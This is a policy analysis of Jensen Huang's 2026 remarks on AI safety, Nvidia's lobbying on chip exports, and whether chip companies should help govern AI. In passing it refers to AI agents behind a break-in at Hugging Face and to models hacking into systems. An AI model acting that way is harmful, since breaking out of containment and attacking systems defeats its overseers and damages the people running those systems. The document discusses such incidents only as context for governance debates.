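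His rejection of new laws also put him at odds with members of both parties. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a government testing programme before release. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, joined Hinton and Bengio in signing the statement against superintelligence. Neither the bill nor the statement was a reaction to what Huang said in September 2026, but they show that people outside the labs and in both parties were concerned about advanced AI. Trump's explanation that politics was behind the push to slow down is therefore at best incomplete.

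### The charges against Huang

Critics most often point to Huang's conflict of interest. Hong observes that developing AI at full speed helps Nvidia sell chips, but adds that stronger defences against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips. DigiconAsia, a trade publication, argues that Huang's views conveniently protect Nvidia from scrutiny. Huang hasn't really answered this charge. He usually responds by questioning the motives of people who warn about AI, but his own conflict would remain even if they have conflicts too, as they may well do.

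Critics accuse Huang of inconsistency partly over speed and regulation, where his statements are easier to reconcile than some of them think. In a different example, from DigiconAsia, Huang describes other companies' calls for regulation as attempts to capture the regulator, yet he campaigns against export controls that cost Nvidia sales. He could reply that opposing a rule is different from asking for one that hurts your rivals. Even so, anyone who discounts Anthropic's arguments because Anthropic might profit should discount Nvidia's for the same reason.

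Huang said on CBS, as quoted by Hong, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Anyone could agree with this, because it leaves open how fast companies should go, which is the point in dispute.

Critics have also found factual errors in the statements. Klein raised the most important one, pointing out that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were never a product awaiting release. Some critics have been careless too. DigiconAsia cites Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell as Turing Award winners, but Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, has never won the award.

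Another complaint is that Huang passes responsibility to his customers. The podcast Search Engine's *One man could slow down AI. He won't. Why?* (2026) calls him arguably the one person who could slow the race, and asks whether his confidence comes from conviction, insulation or salesmanship. The episode came out on October 16, two days after Huang said he would cut off an irresponsible developer. Its title overestimates what he could do alone, but Nvidia could do more than it does, such as by asking large customers about their containment before filling an order.

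Nvidia has responded to this complaint mainly by offering a new safety platform. Justin Boitano, a vice president at the company, said the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if labs had been using it for evaluations early on, according to Hong. That may be true, but labs still decide whether to use it.

Lance Ulanoff's complaint was more personal. In TechRadar's *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview*, published on September 25, he calls Huang disconnected from ordinary people's lives, which worries him because Huang has so much power over AI. He concedes that some people calling for a slowdown are also billionaires and chief executives. Wealth is therefore a poor guide to which side is right, though it may explain why some of Huang's remarks about jobs sounded glib.

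### Reactions outside the United States

Chinese business and technology media covered Huang's quarrel with Hinton closely, and not all of them took Huang's side. Kuai Keji gave most of its coverage to Huang's case, including his remark that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions. The 21st Century Business Herald led with Hinton's rebuttal. An article by 冷眸, with a headline about what America should really worry about, highlighted Huang's views that China and the United States should cooperate on AI safety and that American limits on chip exports may hurt American companies. Both views would appeal to Chinese readers, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

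In South Korea, whose memory makers depend heavily on AI, Song (2026) presented the attack on Hinton in the daily *Segye Ilbo* as part of a split in the technology industry over whether to control the pace of AI. This description is fair and avoids the American habit of treating the dispute as a contest between Huang and "doomers".

Foreign governments were much quieter. King Charles had voiced concern at Dumfries House, but he doesn't speak for the British government. No foreign government, including China's and Taiwan's, seems to have formally answered Huang's September remarks. Taiwan has reason to be tactful, since Huang was born there and Nvidia is one of TSMC's largest customers.

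### What does the public think?

Many Americans were worried about AI well before Huang's September remarks. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. People in much of Asia tend to be more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

The American result doesn't directly contradict Huang's claim about 2030, because people may be worried about their jobs or fake videos rather than extinction. Huang might also say the result proves his point about alarmism, since people have heard so many frightening predictions. A single survey can't show whether he is right.

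In an August 2024 Pew survey, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. This is awkward for Huang, who wants companies to police their own releases, and for anyone who expects the public to trust a regulator instead. Fifty-eight percent worried more that regulation would not go far enough, and 21 percent worried more that it would go too far.

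None of these questions was about Huang or chip companies, and no major poll seems to have measured public trust in either on AI safety. Someone who distrusts "AI companies" may be thinking of ChatGPT and have no opinion about the firm that made the processors. Nvidia might poll better than the labs because people blame it less, or worse because it profits from all of them.

Press and social media reactions aren't a representative measure of opinion. Columnists write about remarks they find striking, and most people who post replies already feel strongly. One reader called Huang "a joke these days" in a reply to the Tom's Hardware article, but the site's readers buy graphics cards and may have other grievances against Nvidia.

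## Do executives' statements change policy?

American policy on AI chips shifted in Nvidia's favor several times in 2025 and began to shift against it in late 2026. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued the company's case throughout, but his speeches may not have caused the favorable changes. Governments have their own reasons for what they do, and Nvidia can influence them in other ways. Most of the evidence concerns exports to China, because Nvidia has pressed hardest there and officials have had to make clear decisions.

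### Four routes of influence

A chip company could influence policy in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence. Its executives can argue in public or talk to officials in private. The company can also pay lobbyists, and it may be so important to the economy that officials avoid harming it without anyone asking them to.

| Route | Evidence that it worked | Why the evidence can mislead |
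|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Officials start using the executive's argument or wording soon afterwards | They may have heard it privately, or from someone else |
| Private access | A decision changes after a meeting, and people who were present say why | People who leak accounts often belong to one side of the dispute |
| Paid lobbying | A bill gains or loses the passages the lobbyists were working on | Other companies and officials may have wanted the same change |
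| Economic weight | Officials cite jobs, share prices or trade when they side with the company | It leaves few records and makes the other routes more effective |

Cases where companies lost are a useful check on all four. If Nvidia makes the same argument to the same people twice, but wins only once, something besides the argument must have affected the result.

### The AI Diffusion rule

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule. It let about 18 close allies buy advanced chips freely, capped sales to most other countries and continued to block sales to China. The same day, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule misguided and praised Trump's first administration. Anthropic urged the government to keep the rule and strengthen it. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration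 announced that it would rescind the rule.

The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, which was Nvidia's argument. It also complained that the rule put dozens of friendly countries in a second tier, as those countries' governments had for months. Oracle and Microsoft had objected to the rule too. On the day of the announcement, Trump was in Saudi Arabia, where Nvidia had just agreed to a large sale, and he was undoing much of Biden's work in any case.

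Because Trump scrapped the rule, Nvidia's campaign against it would look like a success whether or not it changed his decision. To use invented numbers, if he was already 90 percent likely to scrap the rule and Nvidia's opposition raised that to 95 percent, then given that he did scrap it, the chance that Nvidia made the difference is 5 in 95, or about 5 percent.

### The H20 and the H200

Huang's friendship with Trump began with a dinner in 2025 at Mar-a-Lago, the president's club in Florida. Huang told Boak that he was in the area to collect an award and that Trump invited him to drop by. Senator Warren later complained that Huang had time for a $1 million-a-head dinner there but not for a Senate committee.

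On April 9, 2025, NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits, after Huang attended a dinner at the club. The same day, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip, so it would have been wrong to infer from the dinner's timing that Huang had stopped the restriction.

Nvidia did better that summer. Huang met Trump in July, and a few days later the company said the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. This was a version of the argument Huang had been making for months, that a ban would only push China to build its own chips. In August Trump said he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue from these sales and Huang had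 talked him down to 15.

But Lutnick also linked the licences to trade talks over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed and China had been restricting. Huang's argument may have helped Trump justify a concession he had other reasons to make. Nvidia gained little from the licences because the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

In December 2025, days after another meeting with Huang, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is older than Nvidia's best chips but much more powerful than the H20. The government would take a 25 percent cut. Caputo and Curi (2026) write in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Huang has largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that such sales are good for national security because they keep China dependent on American suppliers.

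This is probably the best example of a chip executive's argument affecting policy. But Nvidia also wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, its newer generation of chips, and Trump refused after several advisers objected. Huang had the same access and made much the same argument in both cases. He seems to have succeeded with the chip that officials already considered a tolerable risk.

Nvidia's position also depended on the officials who carried out the policy. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Caputo and Curi's sources say that in May, August and November 2026 Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick and Kessler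 resisted it. At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would start a trade war with China and, after losing the argument, offered to "develop some options and come back".

These accounts come from unnamed officials, most of whom seem to have disagreed with Lutnick, and his department denies part of them. Nobody in the article says that Nvidia asked for the delay. But CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, spoke with government officials several times a day, and that Lutnick was one of them. Lutnick may have been protecting Nvidia, the trade talks or both. The reporting so far can't separate the effect of private access from that of economic weight.

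### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia has found Congress harder to persuade than the president. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of the annual defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip designers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members attach measures to it that might not pass alone.

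Nvidia said the act was meant to solve "a problem that does not exist". Huang told reporters it would be even worse for the country than the Diffusion rule. In December, congressional leaders left the act out of the final bill.

Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the act, blames Nvidia's lobbying for its defeat. At a Senate hearing a year later, he told Huang that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists in this town" to fight it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). But the White House had also opposed the act, which may have been enough to defeat it. The act failed even though Amazon and Microsoft, which would have been among the American buyers given priority, supported it.

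The procedure also helped Nvidia. A small group of party leaders and committee chairs negotiates the final defence bill, and an added measure usually needs the consent of the chair whose committee covers the subject. Supporters of a measure have to win over everyone in that group, so a lobbyist may need to persuade only one of them to block it.

### How much the industry spends on lobbying

Banks's $5 million is close to the official figure. Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million of lobbying in 2025, according to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026). That total covers every subject, not just Banks's bill. It is nearly eight times the roughly $640,000 Nvidia reported in 2024, and the company spent even less in 2023.

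AMD and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main American trade group, started with higher lobbying spending. Each has reported roughly one to a few million dollars a year since 2023. Full totals for 2026 won't be available until companies file their fourth-quarter reports in January 2027.

CBS News puts the campaign to keep selling to China at nearly $10.5 million, but Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of that in the filings. CBS also says Teter, a long-standing member of the trade group's board, helped direct its lobbying. Adding up such figures requires care about whose money is being counted, because Nvidia, AMD and the trade group's other members all pay dues to it.

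The AI labs now spend on a similar scale. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported $3.17 million in lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports another jump across the industry in the third quarter, as both parties criticised AI companies and regulation became more likely. Companies lobby more when they are in trouble, so high spending can coincide with bad results for them even if the lobbying helps.

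These sums are tiny compared with what Nvidia has at stake. The H20 licence requirement cost it $4.5 billion. A $10.5 million campaign would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of another such loss by about a quarter of a percentage point, so Nvidia would be sensible to spend the money even if it expected such campaigns to fail almost every time.

The filings also leave out a good deal of executives' contact with officials. American law generally requires individuals to register as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time working for a client on lobbying. A chief executive who takes an occasional call from the president falls well below that threshold.

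Nvidia also formed a political action committee in August 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*). Such a committee collects donations from a company's staff and shareholders and can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether being a donor helps people get meetings with members of Congress. A campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, telling some that the attendees were donors and others only that they were constituents. The member or chief of staff met the group in about 12 percent of cases when the office expected donors and in about 2 percent when it didn't. The experiment didn't track what the members did afterwards. Huang already had plenty of access to the president, so the committee would be more useful to Nvidia in Congress.

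### The chip bills of 2026

Banks tried again in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, and in July he got it into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By late September the situation looked much like that of 2025, with Nvidia and AMD lobbying the administration to remove or soften the act (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026).

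Then came the scandal over Huang. In November reports emerged of his affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American intelligence suspected her of being a Chinese agent. Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, so he is again responsible for keeping the promises he signed in the Accord. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, he said that he had not believed she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he never gave her confidential information.

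The government acted quickly once the story was public. On November 16 the Commerce Department released an interim rule to close a loophole in the chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. On December 3, shortly before Huang testified, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three bills to the defence package. He had never signalled support for them before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says Scott's was the last approval the bills needed.

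The three bills do different things:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
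- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and would give allied countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

None of these measures was law as of December 4, 2026. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the defence bill because he wants the money in it, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, sees as high as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures pass. He expects a trade in which Trump gets Huang back at Nvidia and Congress gets more control over chips.

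The fight is unusually easy to compare with the one in 2025. In both years the Senate's version of the bill contained a measure from Banks that Nvidia opposed, and the president and nearly all the members of Congress were the same. Democrats had won the November election but would not take their new seats until January. If the bills pass, Nvidia will have lost despite having a larger political operation than when it won. The scandal is the obvious explanation, though the election result and a year of smuggling prosecutions probably contributed, and we can't separate their effects with only two cases.

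Chip companies still influenced the details. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. Lobbyists often seek changes like this when they can't stop a bill.

The Chip Security Act also shows that a company and its trade group can take different positions. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the act's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not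 respond to requests for comment.

If Foster is right, Congress spent months hearing doubts about feasibility from a group whose best-informed member didn't share them. Nvidia may have had other objections, such as cost or foreign customers' trust, and a trade group speaks for many companies. Foster's account is still a good reason to ask chip companies technical questions directly and get the answers on the record.

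By December the pressure had changed what Nvidia was saying. Huang told the Senate committee that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The GAIN AI Act, which he had fought a year earlier, had a similar purpose. He also said that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. Three days before the hearing, according to Faisal, the company had announced that smaller cloud operators outside the United States would have to use its tracking software.

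### Overriding state AI laws

Nvidia also wanted the 2025 defence bill to override state AI laws. On December 3, Huang told reporters that state-by-state regulation of AI would bring the industry to a halt, and he called for a single federal standard. Republican leaders had been trying to add the override to the bill, but they failed, as they had in July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

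The same defence bill left out both the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed, and the override, which it supported. Nvidia's power can't easily explain both omissions. A simpler explanation is that Congress finds it hard to agree on anything new about AI, so a company is more likely to get its way when it opposes a change than when it wants one.

Eight days after Huang's remarks, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The timing is weak evidence that Huang persuaded him, because a draft of the order had leaked in November and Trump had already demanded a single federal standard. OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were also financing a political group that wanted a single standard, with far more money than Nvidia spent on lobbying that year.

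An executive order can't repeal a state law. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law later that month, and Congress does not seem to have passed an override since.

### From Huang's remarks to the Accord

The Accord is the closest thing to a test of whether Huang's statements about safety, rather than exports, changed policy. On September 15, 2026, he said the country needed no new laws. Two weeks later the White House announced the Accord, a voluntary agreement that created no new laws and made each company responsible for its own safety, much as he had urged.

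But Trump preferred a voluntary approach before Huang spoke. Boak reports that in June he signed an order for the government to screen new models before release if developers volunteered them. David Sacks and the Speaker of the House also leaned toward a voluntary approach. The administration already held the view Huang was expressing.

Other people had more influence on the contents of the Accord. Mascellino points out that the clause about stopping models from hacking into systems followed a run of disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Outside evaluation was the first step in Amodei's plan. Huang supported audits when Klein asked him, but he hadn't campaigned for them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which resembles a mild version of Amodei's second step. Huang's main slogan was about release, but the Accord also covers training.

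Amodei praised the result at the White House meeting. Open Magazine reported him saying that "if we do this right", they could "win safely". Both sides could claim some success, because Huang got an agreement without legal force, and Amodei got outside checks and a statement that the government might eventually turn the measures into law.

The Accord does not mention chip sales, and no public evidence shows that anyone tried to include them. Five of the six signatories are best known as AI developers, and they had little reason to invite limits on their own supply of chips. The omission also suits Nvidia, but that alone does not show that Huang kept the subject out.

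The government also sought influence over Nvidia. Huang testified that Trump called him twice during the 11 days he was out of the job. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Administrations don't usually try this hard to influence who runs a private company. Its concern probably reflects Nvidia's economic importance as much as Trump's affection for Huang, so officials may consider Nvidia's interests even when Huang says nothing.

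### What research on corporate influence adds

Political scientists have tried to measure corporate influence in many more cases than Nvidia's. The most thorough attempt is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They took a random sample of 98 lobbying issues in Washington, interviewed more than 300 advocates and followed each issue for about four years. Policy did not change at all in roughly 60 percent of cases. The side with more money won only slightly more often, partly because most sides were mixed coalitions and a rich company usually faced other rich companies.

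The GAIN AI Act fits this pattern well, with Nvidia on one side and Amazon and Microsoft on the other. The study also gives a base rate. If most proposals fail regardless of who opposes them, the failure of one that Nvidia opposed is weak evidence of Nvidia's power. But Baumgartner and his colleagues studied issues that had already reached lobbyists, so they couldn't count the proposals that nobody made because everyone assumed a powerful industry would block them. Their cases also date from around 2000, when no chip designer was worth trillions of dollars.

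In a survey experiment on chief executives' public statements, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel asked more than 3,000 Americans about an Indiana religious freedom law that critics said would let businesses turn away gay customers. About half of the people who read nothing about discrimination supported the law, compared with about 40 percent of those who first read of concerns that it would allow discrimination. It made little difference whether the survey attributed those concerns to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to another executive, to a mayor or to nobody.

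An executive's message can therefore change opinions, but the executive's name may add little. If so, Huang's fame matters mostly because it gets his arguments into the news. However, the experiment was about an easily understood moral question, and Huang's name might influence people more on a technical one. It also measured opinions immediately after people read the message and did not test whether any legislator changed a vote.

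No published experiment seems to have tested chip executives' messages on AI regulation. The closest large study, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, consists of three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about the immediate harms. This is evidence against the complaint that doom stories distract the public from other problems. The experiments didn't test Huang's complaint that such stories frighten people away from a useful technology, or how people react when a chip seller tells them not to worry.

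*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping what officials think the problem is, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information that regulators need. These counts reflect what the experts believe happens and don't measure how often it works. The experts were also talking mainly about AI developers.

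The categories are still useful for chip companies. Huang's case for selling to China is agenda-setting, because it shifts the question from whether sales arm a rival to whether they keep that rival dependent. If Nvidia knew that the trade group's doubts about chip tracking were unfounded, those doubts are an example of an industry controlling information.

Investigators may soon have much better evidence than interviews and anonymous leaks. Senior Democrats on two congressional committees have opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Scott told Huang that he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott's committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear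 voluntarily on December 17. Messages between Teter and Lutnick from the weeks when the Commerce Department held back the curbs could show whether Nvidia asked for the delay.

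## Should chip companies have a part in governing AI safety?

Chip companies already influence AI policy through lobbying and private conversations, so denying them an official role would not remove their influence. People often disagree about such a role because they have different roles in mind.

### Four possible roles

- A chip company can give technical advice. Its engineers tell officials what a chip can measure, and how long a new feature would take to build.
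- The law can bind it. The company then has to follow rules about its own conduct, such as building location checks into its chips.
- It can enforce rules on its customers by checking who they are and refusing to supply those who break the rules.
- It can help to decide what the rules are, with a vote or something close to one.

Chip executives have advised the government on AI before. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed Huang and Lisa Su to a 22-member board advising it on AI in critical infrastructure. That November the board helped produce a framework of voluntary responsibilities for cloud and compute providers, AI developers and others. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees two months later, when Trump returned to office.

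An argument for giving chip companies one of these roles can fail to support another, or even count against it. Their knowledge of chips is a good reason to ask them for advice but not to give them a vote, just as courts hear expert witnesses without putting them on the jury. Nvidia's large market share makes it useful to regulate the company but risky to let it write the rules. Its financial interest also counts against giving it a vote and is, if anything, a reason to regulate it.

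### The case for a role

The most common argument is based on the supply chain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls compute a convenient point of control because chips are easy to count and few companies make them. A government can deal with a handful of chip designers and foundries much more easily than with thousands of software developers.

This is a reason to regulate chip companies, and perhaps to have them enforce rules, but not to let them write any. That reason may also weaken. The same paper notes that dangerous work may come to need less compute, in which case governments would have to monitor more and more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated enough for hardware controls to remain practical. If so, governments should write the rules soon and not wait for companies to volunteer.

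Another argument is that suppliers know where compute goes. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose four jobs for compute providers: securing AI systems against theft and attack, recording how much compute each customer uses, verifying customers' identities and activities, and cutting off customers who break the rules. They think a provider can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or only running one.

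But their proposal is about cloud operators. Chip designers are often several contracts away from a lab and know much less. In his Senate testimony about chips that may have reached China, Huang said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". If Nvidia can't be sure which country its chips are in, it is unlikely to know what people are doing with them.

Chip companies have technical skills that governments lack. In October, AMD's chief, Lisa Su, told reporters in Taipei that the most important thing was that "we work together as an ecosystem" (Stan, 2026, *AMD's chief says demand is outrunning supply*). She proposed no rules and named no regulator, though she praised the Super Intelligence Force, a new Trump administration body with no budget or legal authority. Officials can get technical help without partnering with the companies, by hiring engineers and requiring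 companies to answer questions on the record. If Congressman Foster is right that Nvidia privately called chip tracking feasible while its trade group doubted it, cooperation alone doesn't guarantee that officials hear what the engineers know.

Hardware checks depend most on chip companies, because nobody else can build a secure key into an Nvidia processor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the technology is a smaller obstacle than getting Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD to adopt it before governments force them to. It suggests that the companies might prefer one international standard to different requirements in every market.

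However, a government that needs a company's work may not need its consent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures governments could take to oversee chip manufacturers, including restricting their equipment and materials, inspecting factories to check that they make only authorised designs, and verifying that new chips contain the required controls. Unwilling engineers might still do only the minimum the rule requires, so it makes sense to consult them about how a check should work, even if they have no say in whether to require it.

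### The case against

According to the transcript published by Hendrix, Senator Warren accused Huang at the December hearing of enriching Nvidia for years at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had allowed it. She was talking about exports, but a chip company has the same kind of financial conflict of interest over safety rules that would slow its sales.

The strongest reply to the conflict-of-interest objection is that almost everyone who knows enough to help has some stake in the result. AI labs sell models, and many independent researchers depend on grants or on the labs for access. Excluding all of them would leave officials with advisers who know less. This reply supports letting chip companies give advice, which officials can compare with other evidence and discount, but it doesn't support giving them a vote, which would count in full whatever their motive.

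Making chips also doesn't give a company special knowledge of how models behave. Huang comes close to conceding this when he calls Nvidia's technology general-purpose and says the company doesn't run its customers' businesses. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even a cloud operator can't yet verify whether a customer ran a particular safety evaluation unless it has direct access to the customer's code and data. Nvidia is qualified to speak as a developer because it trains its own models and builds software to contain agents. TSMC and SK Hynix are experts in chips and memory but know very little about deception in language models.

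If a supplier alone decided which labs were safe enough to have chips, it would hold a power that no voter had given it. Sastry and colleagues warned about this kind of concentration of power in 2024. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, objected more broadly to industry discretion in September, saying that self-regulation does not work, Stan reports.

Heim and colleagues reasonably reply that governments already make private companies police their customers. Airlines, for example, have to check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. But an airline doesn't decide for itself who is a threat to national security. The comparison supports having chip companies carry out someone else's decisions, which is a smaller role than Huang offered when he said he would cut off an irresponsible customer.

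The broadest objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends over time to reflect what concentrated industries want, because they have more resources than the general public and more reason to use them. The risk is greater when technology changes quickly and companies know far more than their regulators, both of which are largely true of AI chips. Capture can happen without bribery or even much pressure. *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in November after the US government assured it that his return posed no risk to national security. Having given that assurance, the government may find it awkward to be strict with Nvidia.

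*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns of capture but concludes that governments should not create a central AI regulator. It points out that schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies all stand to lose from AI and could capture a regulator too. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a compromise in which governments set the goals and private regulators compete to find the best ways to meet them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral party either. Private regulators who depend on fees from the companies they oversee may also compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

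Defenders of an official role can reply that excluding chip companies from official meetings would not prevent regulatory capture, because Nvidia's general counsel could still phone the commerce secretary. This is a good argument for making the company's advice public, but not for giving the company more power.

### How other industries handle dangerous products

Governments have made suppliers in several other industries partly responsible for what their customers do. The table compares three of these arrangements with current US rules for AI chips.

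| Industry | Who sets the rule | Who checks compliance | What happens to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis (US policy of November 2026) | The White House, with standards from a federal agency | The same agency tests suppliers and their screening tools | Loses its federally funded customers |
| Nuclear exports | National governments, following shared guidelines | National licensing offices, with international inspectors in the buyer's country | Gets no licence, and risks fines or prison if it exports anyway |
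| Banking | National law, following international standards | Bank regulators | Pays fines, and may face limits on its growth or lose its licence |
| AI chips | The Commerce Department for exports, nobody for a customer's safety | The Commerce Department, for exports only | Faces fines or prosecution over illegal exports, but no penalty for supplying an unsafe lab |

### DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order supply vaccine researchers, but someone could misuse their products to make a dangerous virus, so many companies screen orders. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff investigate any match. The company also checks that the customer is a genuine researcher. If it still has doubts, it can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

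The gene synthesis industry designed most of its screening itself. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a consortium that companies formed in 2006, partly to lobby for sensible regulation, and that faded because it relied on volunteers. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper check with no human review. Critics thought it less effective than many companies' existing checks, and the manufacturers withdrew it within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which adopted a common screening protocol. Its members now include large Chinese companies such as BGI.

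Voluntary screening of DNA orders did badly when outsiders tested it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, described one test to a Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024). With the FBI's approval, his team ordered fragments of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, for a buyer with no ties to influenza research, and 36 shipped them. None of the companies broke any law. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the methods of a 2025 study with a similar conclusion caused heated debate, but that several unpublished tests also found screening inadequate.

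IFP, a Washington think tank, attributes the failure largely to cost. Each company pays for its own screening, but the public gets the benefit, so careful companies lose business to careless ones. This is much like the race between labs, and it gives responsible companies a reason to want regulation. The consortium had asked Congress for regulation, as Esvelt told the senators. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls this kind of industry support relatively rare. It also warns that rules could entrench large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

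The White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test suppliers' screening by trying to get past it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers with only private customers can ignore the policy. It takes full effect in October 2027, so nobody can yet say how well it works.

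Chip companies can check their customers, as DNA suppliers do, but they have no equivalent of the suppliers' sequence check. A DNA order contains the sequence, which may show that it is dangerous, while an order for 10,000 AI chips shows only who wants them and roughly how much computing the chips can do.

Chip companies do have the advantage that fewer of them would need to cooperate. There are about 200 gene synthesis companies, and IFP's model suggests that screening achieves little until more than half of them take part. Nvidia alone supplies more than half of the world's AI computing power. But DNA screening relies partly on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen, so any order is a risk. A frontier lab would know which chip companies had refused it and could go to another. Uncertainty might still deter smugglers, who work through shell companies and can't tell which sales will lead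 to an inspection.

### Nuclear exports

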